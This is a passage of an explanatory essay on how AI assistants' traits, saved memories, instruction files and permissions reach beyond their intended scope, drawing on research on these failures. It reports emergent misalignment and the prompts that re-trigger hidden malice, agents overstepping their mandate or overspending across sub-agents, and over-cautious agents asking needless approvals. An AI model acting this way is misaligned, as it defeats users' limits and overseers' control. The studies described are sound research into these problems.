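This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. Suppose that 10% of responses mention a creature and that a training step makes those responses 1.2 times as likely on average. The share rises to 12%. This increase of two percentage points equals the covariance (0.02) between whether a response mentions a creature and the factor by which training changes its probability. Creatures become more common whenever training favours the responses that contain them, whatever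 the reward was for. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

The first test of the idea used a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended only on the quality of a response, and the experiment varied how often good responses also had an irrelevant trait. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in good responses and rarer when it tended to occur in poor ones, though the reward stayed the same. It could not spread if no response had it to begin with.

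They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong, and rewarded it only for correct answers. They tracked how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model, and the equation's estimate closely followed the change they measured.

For a trait that depends only on the text, the equation is true by definition, so this agreement shows that the estimate works with a limited sample of responses. The agreement doesn't explain why ω is high for some responses and low for others. The measurement is still useful, because during training a developer could track a trait on prompts that never mention the persona and see it spreading before any user did. OpenAI made that comparison for goblins only after the habit was widespread.

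Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help developers identify and address the pressures behind misaligned traits. With the goblins, part of the pressure may have come from how widely the habit could be used. A creature metaphor suits a question about history as easily as one about software, so a model that learns to use it everywhere earns the Nerdy reward on nearly any task.

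### Tying a trait to its prompt

If a trait spreads because nothing in training limits it to a particular context, a developer can try to add that limit with inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that requests the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will learn to show the trait only when told to.

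*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests this on a severe form of bleed caused by training. Fine-tuning a model on code with security holes can make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers trained models on such code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, the models didn't show the wider malice when they had no system prompt or one that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

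A likely reason is that the instruction leaves training with less to change. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the model's score for each correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If an instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The model can produce the bad example mostly by following the instruction, so its behaviour without the instruction changes less.

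On this account, an instruction that does not bring out the trait before training will not contain it either. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Wichers and colleagues that stronger instructions go with better results. The paper also found that many inoculation prompts are weak. In its experiments on emergent misalignment, they often failed to bring out either the general malice or the specific fault, such as bad medical advice, perhaps because the untrained model refused to follow them. The researchers generated ten rewordings of one prompt and kept the best, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor", which brought out more malice. For some other traits, they had no prompt that worked well.

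This may explain why the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. The prompt resembled an accidental inoculation, since the reward applied only when it was present. But it was a request for playfulness, not creatures, so it presumably made goblins only a little more likely, and the rest of the increase had to come from changes to the weights. A training prompt with an explicit request for creature metaphors might have kept goblins out of responses to other prompts. This is a guess, because the studies of inoculation used supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples, while the goblins arose in reinforcement learning.

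Inoculation also doesn't remove the trait. In the experiment with insecure code, the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the malice back. "You write insecure code" did so to some degree, and so did "You write secure code", which is a reasonable instruction for a coding assistant. Although the training prompt was about being evil, the malice had become linked to something broader that included any mention of writing code. An operator who knew nothing about the training could trigger it by accident. A test with no system prompt would miss the problem, so testers need to try prompts that resemble the training prompt and ordinary prompts on the same subject.

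A leak like this is merely annoying when the trait is a verbal tic, but when the trait is malice, it can be worse than constant malice, which developers would notice before release.

### Should a good character be the same everywhere?

There is a case against confining traits at all. People think well of someone who behaves the same at work and at home, and a model that was honest only when its prompt mentioned honesty would not be honest in any useful sense. The spread of traits can also be useful in training. OpenAI trained a model on a small amount of data that rewarded honesty, openness to correction, fairness and similar traits in realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and science. The model improved on a range of related behaviours and became measurably more truthful, which would not have happened if traits always stayed within the context where they were trained.

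Shared weights spread good traits as well as tics, and the developer has to decide which traits should spread. A reasonable test is to ask why a trait is desirable and whether that reason still holds for the other output. ChatGPT should be truthful in conversation because people rely on what it tells them, and an employer relies just as much on a résumé it writes. Playfulness is desirable with the Quirky personality because the user enjoys it, a reason that doesn't apply to the employer.

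By this test, honesty, respect for the user's limits and basic competence should apply to every persona and output. This is consistent with OpenAI's rule that a personality changes neither abilities nor safety rules, and with the principle that a name or a favourite colour should not affect a maths answer. Humour, slang, chattiness and pet words should appear only where someone asked for them.

Even honesty can be applied to the wrong output. If a user wants a scene in which a swindler lies to a widow, the swindler's lines should be false. Honesty applies to what the model itself tells the user, so the model can write a character's lies without deceiving anybody.

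The accountable professional is a harder case for anyone who wants one character everywhere. Its commitments are good, and it is hard to think of a task where missing information or false premises don't matter. Yet the persona made Qwen3-8B worse on half of the tests, because the model became more inclined to object whether or not there was anything to object to. A professional who applies the same principle consistently asks a question when the brief has a gap and gets straight to work when it doesn't.

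A warm model should also write differently for different readers. A kind doctor is gentle with a frightened patient but brief in the medical notes, where a colleague needs to find the dose. A model that used the same reassuring phrases in both would be repeating its wording without considering what each reader needs.

A test for bleed therefore has to treat traits differently. With the Cynical persona selected, a tester should check that a résumé contains no sarcasm, which would show that the persona's style had affected the wrong output, and no invented qualifications, which would show that honesty had not carried over to the résumé.

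## Saved preferences and project instruction files

A ChatGPT personality applies to every chat, including ones about work the user wasn't thinking of when choosing it. Other instructions can also stay in effect after the conversation they came from, often without a full record of what they were meant to cover. Suppose a user editing an essay tells an assistant, "Always use British spelling," and the assistant saves only those words. A month later, when the user asks it to edit code for an American company, it may use British spelling there too.

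### What happens to scope when an instruction is saved

Custom instructions are text that a user types into an app's settings and the software adds to each new conversation. Only the limits the user wrote down carry over to those conversations. "British spelling in my essays" would exclude code, but few people think of code while editing an essay, so they may leave out "in my essays".

Automatic memory consists of notes that a model or the software around it makes during a conversation. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple and common way to use them, inserting all the notes as text before the next conversation. Other systems keep the notes in a database and fetch those that resemble the new request. In either case, a note like "prefers British spelling" records the instruction but not the essay it was given for.

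Coding agents can at least limit a saved note to the project it came from. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code stores its automatic notes separately for each repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. A spelling note made while working on the essay would therefore not carry over to the American company's repository, but it would still apply to any scripts in the essay's repository.

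People also keep instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with their code. A file's folder shows which code its rules cover. Nothing similar shows when a rule should end, so Anthropic advises users to review the files periodically and delete outdated rules.

### Withholding a preference where it does not belong

Applying a preference that is still in force to a task it doesn't suit is overreach, and BenchPreS tests for this in formal letters. The researchers invented ten users, each with about 150 remembered attributes. Five of these are preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. The models write 39 messages for each user, including one to a tax agent about a discrepancy. Three annotators decided which preferences suited each message, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. For example, the message to the tax agent can include bold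 text but not jokes.

Another model judged which preferences appeared in each message. The researchers then repeated the test with an extra instruction to use only the suitable preferences.

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable, with extra prompt | Unsuitable, with extra prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 85% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 85% | 41% |
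| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 87% | 22% |

Yoon and colleagues tested ten models and concluded that those that apply suitable preferences more often also misapply preferences more often. Mistral 7B fits this pattern, applying preferences in 50% of suitable cases and 38% of unsuitable ones. The four models in the table don't, because they applied suitable preferences about equally often but differed widely in misuse. The extra prompt also reduced misuse by 19 to 74 points while reducing wanted use by at most four. So the models could distinguish many of these cases correctly, and without the prompt they seem to have treated each saved preference as an order.

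Those cases were easy by design. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested subtler ones on newer models. Each of its 1,227 pairs combines one saved preference and one request with two situations. In one pair, the saved preference is for only hand-poured, single-origin coffee, and the user asks what to get at a market stall. In the first situation, the user's wristband has plenty of credit, and in the second it has only enough for the self-serve urn. The preference should guide the first answer but not the second.

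When the models chose from four ready-made replies, Claude Opus 5 did best, choosing suitably in both situations in 66% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, Opus 5 responded suitably in both situations in 9% of the scored pairs, and the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did so in 18%. Most often, the models followed the preference both times, in 71–92% of pairs across the eight models. In the coffee example, Opus 5 chose the urn coffee from the list, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

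That advice isn't clearly wrong for somebody who drinks only one kind of coffee, and the scoring is strict, since even implicit reliance on the preference in the second situation counts as a failure. But the saved notes caused most of the reliance. For the six models tested with and without the notes, reliance in the second situation averaged 65–84 with them and 8–16 without them, on a scale from 0 to 100.

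Fetching only relevant notes wouldn't solve this. In 99.4% of pairs, a classifier given the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations, because coffee is the topic in both.

Stricter prompts helped somewhat. One that explained that a preference can be true without being applicable raised GPT-6 Astra's success in writing from 18% to 27%. In the multiple-choice version, it also made seven of the eight models use preferences less often where they belonged. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drawback of this kind. Reminding DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate lowered its scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for personal advice. The prompt in BenchPreS also explicitly asked for the suitable preferences, which may be why it had a smaller negative effect.

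*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also tests whether an assistant returns to the same preference so often that the user tires of it, a fault that can't be detected from a single reply.

### Noticing that a preference is out of date

Residue includes following a saved preference after the user has changed it. Xiang and colleagues tested this with conversations in which users update or reverse a preference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the old version in 16% of cases when given the whole conversation. The rate was 22–49% with seven systems that store and fetch memories instead.

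One reason is that the old and new versions are about the same topic, so a search finds both. Qwen3-8B answered correctly in 53% of cases when the memory system Mem0 gave it only the new version, but in 26% when it got both.

An agent with outdated memory can perform worse than one with no memory. In an experiment in *TEPA* (2026), users reversed their preferences and the agent received fresh feedback during the session. After a full reversal, an agent that added to its memory but never removed or changed entries succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% for an agent without memory.

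Users often don't say when something has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later message makes an earlier memory outdated without mentioning it. For example, a user who enjoys cycling to work every day asks months later how to recover from a broken leg. The researchers then ask the model whether the user still cycles to work, request a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and ask for this week's commute plan.

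The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55% of all tests, and GPT-5.4 passed 16%. In scenarios like the cycling one, where a change in one part of life affects another, Gemini passed 69% of the direct questions and 55% of the ordinary requests, but only 14% of the questions that assumed the old fact was still true. Most of these memories are facts about a person's life rather than instructions, but many preferences depend on such facts.

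Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a dry heat, and the model is expected to infer that the user has moved, but the user could be on holiday. In another, a user who prefers cycling breaks a leg. The injury only suspends the preference, so a system that deleted it would be wrong again once the leg healed.

Chao and colleagues built a memory system, CUPMem, that does this checking when new information arrives. A model compares the new information with the existing notes, then keeps, replaces or retires each one, or marks the matter as unresolved. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 9% to 68%. Much of the gain came from questions with a false assumption. On ordinary requests that depended on the change, CUPMem passed 32–43%, fewer than Gemini did without it.

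### An experiment with configuration files

Project files don't depend on a model to decide what to save, but an agent can still ignore them. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions to test whether the way people arrange these files affects whether agents follow them. The study tracked one rule, compared with the dozens per task that OctoBench scores. CLAUDE.md told the agent to begin every new or changed function, a named block of code, with the comment `// @tracked`. A program checked each of about 16,000 functions. Without the file, the agent never wrote the comment.

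The main results are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small web project:

| What varied | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Place of the rule in the file | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| A contradicting rule in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

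None of these differences was statistically detectable. For length and contradiction, the data supported the hypothesis of no effect. For position and the number of files, McMillan could rule out only effects larger than about six points.

The task mattered much more. The agent added the comment to 84% of functions when building a button and 45% when reorganising a sidebar. Within a session, the odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function. McMillan noticed that pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test.

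Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because it says longer files reduce adherence. McMillan, by contrast, did not find an effect of length, but measured adherence to only one simple rule. A longer file might still make an agent neglect some of its other rules.

In the sessions with a contradiction, AGENTS.md told the agent to keep comments out of function bodies unless they were documentation. The agent still added the tracking comment just as often. But the tracking rule had two advantages, so this result doesn't show that contradictions are harmless. The rule was more specific, so the agent could treat it as an exception to a general rule about tidiness. It also came later in the input, because McMillan imported AGENTS.md at the top of CLAUDE.md. A fairer test would sometimes swap the two rules between the files. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between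 contradictory rules.

### Scope by directory and by file pattern

Coding tools can also limit where a rule applies by controlling when it enters the model's input. When Claude Code starts, it loads the organisation's instructions, then the user's, then the project's. It reads CLAUDE.md files from the top of the directory tree down to the folder where the user started it, and combines them all. It loads a file in a subfolder only when it reads something in that subfolder.

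Users can also attach a rule to a file pattern. A rule with the pattern `src/api/**/*.ts` loads when the agent reads a TypeScript file anywhere under `src/api`. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* recommends patterns over instruction files in subfolders for rules about code scattered around a project.

These methods keep a rule out of sessions that never touch the relevant code, but they don't enforce its scope. If the agent reads an API file and then moves on to the documentation, the API rules may still be in its input, and the model has to avoid applying them there. An agent can also miss rules it needs. A pattern takes effect when the agent reads a matching file, so an agent that creates a new API file without opening an existing one might never receive the API rules.

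Codex determines scope differently. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex builds its list of instructions once, at the start of a run, taking the user's global file first and then at most one file per folder from the project's root down to the current folder. Files nearer the current folder override earlier ones because they come later in the text. To change the rules temporarily, a user can add AGENTS.override.md, which replaces the ordinary file in the same folder until someone removes it.

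Codex adds the most general files first and stops when their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default, so a long general file can leave no room for the specific rules for the folder where the user is working.

If a company keeps special rules in its payments folder and a user starts Codex from the project's root to fix a payments bug, Codex doesn't load those rules at the start, because it doesn't look beyond the folder where it started. But according to a guide to AGENTS.md by Mintlify, a documentation software company, the file closest to the code being edited takes precedence. OpenCode, another coding agent, combines its sources of instructions, and their order doesn't determine which ones override others. The same file can therefore have a different scope in each tool, so a team that uses several tools should write the limits into the rules themselves.

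### When a project file carries the user's authority

In the payments example, the agent may still find the rules by opening AGENTS.md with a tool. Under the 2025 Model Spec, rules found this way have less authority than they would if the harness had put the file into a user message, as Claude Code does with CLAUDE.md.

Rules from a project instruction file have the same authority as the user's own instructions when they appear in a user message. If the model reads them in a tool result, it should treat them only as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them, for example by saying "Follow the conventions in each folder."

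A user who asks an agent to follow a project's conventions is presumably delegating things like naming and testing, and wouldn't expect a file to determine where the agent sends passwords. It is also unclear how much a user has agreed to when the harness loads a file the user never read. Claude Code partly addresses this by listing files for the user to approve the first time a project's instructions import something from outside the project.

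Under Mintlify's guide, explicit requests in the chat override any AGENTS.md file. The same is true under the Model Spec when the file arrives in an earlier user message, because the chat request has the same rank as that message and comes later.

### British spelling in American code

Under the October 2026 Model Spec, models should not turn a request into a lasting preference unless the user says so. The user with the essay did say "always", so the assistant was right to save the instruction. But "always" refers to time and doesn't specify which kinds of writing the rule covers. A better note would have been "British spelling in essays and in replies to me; elsewhere, match the existing text." The second half is a guess, so the assistant could have shown the user the note before saving it.

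Suppose the note says only "always use British spelling", and the user asks, "Add a colour picker to the company's settings page, with a label." The company's code uses American spelling throughout.

| Output | Spelling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The style property `color` | American | Browsers ignore a property called `colour`. |
| An existing function, `normalizeColor` | Unchanged | Other code calls it by that name. |
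| New names and comments in the code | American | The company's programmers will search for and maintain them. |
| The label on the page | American | The company's customers will read it. |
| The reply to the user | British | The preference is still in force and covers this message. |

Where the user saved the preference affects how much the model has to work out. If it is in the custom instructions, it is part of the input for this job, and the model has to avoid applying it to most of what it writes. If it is in the user's personal rules for Claude Code, it loads before the project's rules, and Anthropic gives the project's rules priority. Those rules determine the spelling only if the company included one about it. Otherwise the model has to infer the house style from the code.

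The model shouldn't delete or rewrite the saved preference after this job, because the user will want it for the next essay. It could add a line to its reply, such as "I kept the American spelling in the code to match the project," so that the user can object.

A test should include the same request for the user's own British website, where the label should say "colour" but the style property should still be `color`. This case would catch a model that gets the company's page right only because it uses American spelling in all code.

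## How far a permission or a job description reaches

Permissions and job descriptions affect whether an agent should do something at all, unlike a spelling preference, which affects how it does its work. A permission allows an action the agent would otherwise have to avoid, such as sending an email or spending money. A job description, such as "you are the assistant in a recipe app", limits which requests the agent should handle. People tend to word both loosely, so the agent has to work out what each one covers.

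### What a yes covers

The office agent's user told it, "Send no email until I have approved the list of recipients." The user then approved a list of twelve people, and the agent sent them invitations to Thursday's meeting. On Wednesday it drafts a reminder to the same people. The user probably wanted to check the recipients of each mailing, although the rule, read literally, now lets the agent send anything to anyone. Whether the reminder needs a new approval is hard to say, since the recipients haven't changed, but an email about redundancies to the same twelve people clearly needs one.

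An approval doesn't automatically extend to the next similar action, because the user gave it on the basis of particular facts. For example, they might have said yes because all twelve people already knew about the meeting. The agent doesn't know the reason, so it can't be sure which differences would matter. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) applies the same principle when judging coding agents, by not counting an earlier approval for different work as authorization.

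*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) spells out the relevant facts for fields such as purchasing and cybersecurity. Each permission is a record. For a purchase, the buyer, vendor, category and currency must match the record, the amount must not exceed a cap, and the record must be active when the agent places the order. One record has to cover the whole action. If G is the set of active records and F the set of fields, an action a is allowed when

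$$\exists\, g \in G \;\; \forall f \in F: \; a_f \in g_f$$

which means that there is a single record whose every field covers the action. The order of the two symbols at the front matters. With "for every field there is some record", an agent could combine permissions. Suppose the user has approved an invitation to the staff and a newsletter to clients. The first approval covers the invitation and the second covers the clients, so together they would seem to allow sending the invitation to clients, which nobody approved.

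When a user replies "Go ahead," the agent has to work out what they permitted from the question they were answering. A yes to "Shall I send this invitation to these twelve people?" covers only that invitation and those people, while a yes to "Shall I send the invitation now and a reminder on Wednesday?" also covers the reminder. An agent can often avoid interrupting the user again by asking the broader question at the start, as long as it says exactly what the user would be agreeing to.

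Permissions can also last too long. *CreepScope* (2026) tests whether an agent's permission still works after its legitimate use has ended, and treats how broad a permission is, when it is granted and when it is revoked as separate matters. For example, an agent that needs the user's calendar for ten minutes may be given the right access but still have it a month later.

### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

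An agent that asked before every step would be useless for long jobs. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec therefore requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of the assistant's "scope of autonomy": the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause (such as spending money or using data), and when it must pause for approval.

The scope can come from the design of a product. If a user has switched on automatic code changes in a coding app and asks the assistant to fix a memory leak, the assistant can edit the code straight away. For a job like the business trip to London, the assistant proposes a scope and the user confirms it. OpenAI suggests recording the result in a form that software can check, and gives five possible fields. The London trip might look like this:

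| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| `allowed_tools` | Travel search, the saved travel account |
| `latest_time` | 24 hours after the user confirms |
| `max_cost` | $4,000 |
| `tool_constraints` | Use the account only for flights, the hotel and local transport |
| `additional_details` | 15–18 March, hotel near Canary Wharf, non-stop flights preferred |

A program can easily check the cost and the time. The permitted sub-goals and the points for pausing have no separate fields, so most of them would end up in the free text, where only a person or another model can check them. Travel insurance for $60, for example, fits the budget and may be available through the same account, but the user never mentioned it. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' authorization, uses a simpler record, a list of resource-action pairs. A pair like `calendar:write` is easy to enforce, but it can't limit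 the permission to Thursday's meeting.

The assistant must stay within the agreed scope even when an action outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If the only suitable hotel would push the total over the limit, to $4,050, the assistant has to ask first, even though the user would probably agree and the room may be gone by morning. If the assistant could exceed the limit whenever it thought the user would approve, the limit would not constrain it. The user can avoid the problem by allowing for it in advance, for example with "up to 5% over if the price is about to rise".

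Every scope also needs a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. Permissions therefore expire by default, even if the user forgets about them, whereas OpenAI generally presumes that earlier context still applies.

When an assistant delegates work, it must make sure that its sub-agents, and any sub-agents of theirs, stay within the same scope and follow later changes, including an order to stop. Copying the record to each of them isn't enough. If three sub-agents book the flights, hotel and transport with a limit of $4,000 each, they could spend $12,000 in total without any of them exceeding its limit. They need a shared budget, or separate budgets that add up to $4,000. The hand-over message must also include the limits, because *The Missing Boundary* found that agents often overstep limits that a summary has left out.

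### When to ask again

An assistant may have reason to check with the user even when the permission is clear. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The user permitted the deletion of promotional emails only, and the assistant could mistake an airline ticket for one. It can guard against that by asking once about the whole list. If it asked about every email, the user would just learn to click yes.

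Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* sets a similar limit. A sample prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 encourages the model to take local, reversible actions such as editing files and running tests. It tells the model to ask before taking actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or visible to others, such as deleting files or sending messages. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises pausing only for destructive or irreversible actions or a real change of scope.

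Anthropic is stricter about agents that handle payments. It recommends a prompt that allows Claude only to prepare a payment request for a person to release, and forbids it to send the payment itself, even when a person says they have checked and approved it. If an operator wants the agent to send payments, Anthropic recommends removing that prohibition and having a person approve each payment call, so that no approval carries over to the next payment.

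This prohibition can reach too far. With some payment tools, a person sees the request only after the agent calls the tool. An agent that obeys the prompt never calls it, so the person has nothing to approve. Anthropic's solution is either to add a separate tool that queues the payment or to remove the prohibition as described above. An operator who writes "never pay" should therefore check whether the approval step is part of the payment tool.

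Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that agents may ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work, which it describes as caution piling up. The guide's remedies for the model's habits include removing lines from the system prompt and from the notes and rules that agents carry. Corrections are one likely cause of the buildup. If an agent deletes a file and the user says "you should have asked me first," the user means before deleting files, but a note saved as just "ask first" applies to everything. A few such notes can outweigh the permission the user gave at the start.

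The same model sometimes ends its turn partway through a long task and offers to continue. It does this more often when the operator has set it to think less. The user then has to give the same permission twice.

Unneeded questions also make the necessary ones less effective. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece by the software vendor Unless, reports figures that Anthropic published when it made automatic approval the default in Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. Human review caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%, so the high approval rate doesn't just reflect harmless commands. Asking a person is therefore much weaker protection than it seems, at least when that person has to approve one command after another.

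An automated check for danger doesn't determine whether an action is within scope. Renaming a file is usually harmless, but it is still wrong if the user asked only for an explanation. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes an earlier test, AmPermBench, in which one product's automatic mode approved most out-of-scope actions. According to the paper, such checks work better when the checking model is told which actions the user has authorized.

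### How often agents overstep

Overstepping often looks like diligence. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to look at a program's dependencies to help find out why a scrollbar was showing. Willison left the computer and came back to find the agent opening windows in Firefox and then Safari to examine the problem, though nobody had mentioned browsers. This is a mild case, because the agent was still working on the right question and opening a window does no lasting harm. But Willison had suggested one method and was surprised to see another, and an agreed list of tools would have prevented that surprise.

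Lim and Neo measured such behaviour in realistic conditions. They took 100 real Claude Code sessions, cut each off partway, and had a language model play the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each continued every session in three scenarios, for a total of 900 runs. A judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model's actions went beyond the user's mandate and how serious they were. The averages were between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten runs received the lowest score.

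In one scenario, the user asks only "how" and "why" questions, such as "why is this slow?", and never requests a change. Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest model. Its developer, Moonshot, had reported that K3 can be too proactive and suspected that training on long tasks was the cause.

The scenario is somewhat ambiguous because the researchers chose sessions in which an agent had written all the code, and a user who has left everything to the agent may well mean "why is this slow?" as a request to fix it. The tested models also continued sessions that another model had presumably begun, and they may have copied how readily it acted. However, a second judge found the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions, and no model stated outright that it was in a test, so the models probably weren't behaving well because they suspected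 one.

Anthropic advises that when a user only describes a problem, Fable 5 should report what it finds and stop. But a model can also be too literal. Anthropic notes that if a user writes "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even when the user wanted it to make them. Anthropic offers one sample prompt that makes Claude act by default and another that makes it wait for a clear instruction, so the operator has to decide which error is worse. A test should mix questions with requests like "find out why this is slow and fix it" to catch both errors.

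Human and automated judges don't always agree on where a permission ends. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark for agents exceeding their delegated authority, compared the two on a validation sample. They agreed on every verdict about whether the agent had finished the task and on 97% of verdicts about whether it had overstepped. In a disputed case, the automated judge took something in the context as permission, and the human read it more narrowly.

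A benchmark could avoid such disputes by stating the permitted scope in the prompt, but *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) argues that this changes what the benchmark measures. The agent no longer has to infer the scope and only has to check its actions against the text. Checking is easier than inferring, so people who write instructions have a good reason to state the scope.

### Training a model for one job

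A company that builds an assistant for one purpose usually wants it to decline everything else. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared ways to do this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Granite and Llama families. They used ten kinds of task, including judging the sentiment of reviews, summarising, writing stories, running described functions and answering questions. They treated some kinds as the job and others as irrelevant, and measured how often a model refused each kind, including irrelevant kinds it hadn't seen in training.

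The simplest method is a system prompt that tells the model to answer only requests related to the job and to reply "I cannot answer that" to all others. The other methods keep this prompt and add training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on correct answers to relevant requests and on the refusal sentence for irrelevant ones.
- **Preference learning**, here a method called direct preference optimization, gives the model two replies to each request and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. The answer is better for relevant requests, and the refusal for irrelevant ones.
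- **A probe** leaves the model unchanged. A small separate network reads the model's activations and decides whether to accept the request.
- **Circuit breakers** change the activations themselves, so that the model can no longer process irrelevant requests normally.

Circuit-breaker training minimises a weighted sum of two quantities. If r(x) stands for the original model's activations on request x, and r′(x) for those of the trained model, they are

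$$L_{\text{relevant}} = \lVert r(x) - r'(x) \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{irrelevant}} = \max\{0, \cos(r(x), r'(x))\}$$

The first is zero when training leaves the activations for relevant requests unchanged. The second is zero when the new activations for irrelevant requests no longer point in the same general direction as the old ones. After this training, the model often responds to irrelevant requests with nonsense, such as the same few words repeated, which the researchers counted as a refusal. A company would have to detect this output and replace it with a polite message.

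In one experiment, the researchers trained two versions of Mistral, each with several relevant tasks. One was trained to do text tasks, such as summaries and stories, and to refuse maths and programming. The other was trained to do the reverse. The table gives the percentage of requests each version refused. "New irrelevant" means irrelevant requests of kinds that were not in the training data.

| Method | Text: relevant | Text: new irrelevant | Maths: relevant | Maths: new irrelevant |
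|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference learning | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Every trained model refused at least 95% of irrelevant requests of the kinds used in training, while the model given only the prompt refused 70% in the text version and 33% in the maths version. The methods differed mainly on new kinds of irrelevant request. Fine-tuned models answered many of these, though they almost never refused a relevant request and also gave better answers. Models with circuit breakers refused most of them, but they also refused as many relevant requests as the prompted model did, because circuit breakers are designed to preserve the model's behaviour on the job, including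 its mistakes.

In further experiments with a single relevant task, circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning when the training data contained few kinds of irrelevant request, but fine-tuning caught up or overtook them as Yunis and colleagues added more kinds. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. Circuit breakers were also much harder to tune, so the researchers recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are unavailable. They could even limit a model to summaries of news, rather than summaries in general.

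These are small, older models, and current ones probably follow a system prompt more reliably. The results also vary a lot between kinds of task, so small gaps in the table mean little. Refusing everything new isn't quite the right target, because one of the new kinds is general requests, some of which may belong to the job.

### A recipe app and a wine budget

In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model that it is an agent that provides recipes and culinary advice for a recipe app. A user asks for the latest sports news. The model should reply that its expertise is cooking and offer to help with a recipe. The developer never banned sports or wrote "only", so the limit comes from the purpose of the app. OpenAI calls this following the spirit of the instructions.

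Now suppose the user asks, "How much should I spend on wine for a dinner for eight?" The model should answer, even though the question is about money and wine isn't a recipe, because planning a dinner includes choosing the drinks and somebody who runs a recipe app would hardly object. It should say that four bottles are usually enough, give a price range, and perhaps ask what is for dinner. If the user then wants a budget for the whole household, the model should decline, because the answer would no longer help anyone cook or serve a meal. The topics a question mentions are a poor guide to whether the model should answer it. For example, "What can I cook for eight people watching the cup final?" mentions sport, but answering it is clearly part of the app's job.

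A developer may have good reasons for a stricter limit. Every answer costs money, and bad financial advice would hurt the company's reputation. The developer of an app for children's cooking classes might not want it to discuss wine at all, but should say so, since the model can't infer that from "culinary advice".

Strict limits cause many wrong refusals when most requests are relevant. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 requests to an app concern its job, and that the refusal rates for the text version of Mistral apply. The probe would wrongly refuse about 180 relevant requests and answer 4 or 5 irrelevant ones. The fine-tuned model would wrongly refuse about 10 and answer 36. Compared with the fine-tuned model, the probe prevents about 31 irrelevant answers but adds about 171 wrong refusals, so it is the better choice only if an irrelevant answer does more than five times as much harm as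 a wrong refusal. With the rates for the maths version, an irrelevant answer would have to do about twice as much harm. In a recipe app, an answer about football does almost no harm, but a cook who is refused twice may delete the app.

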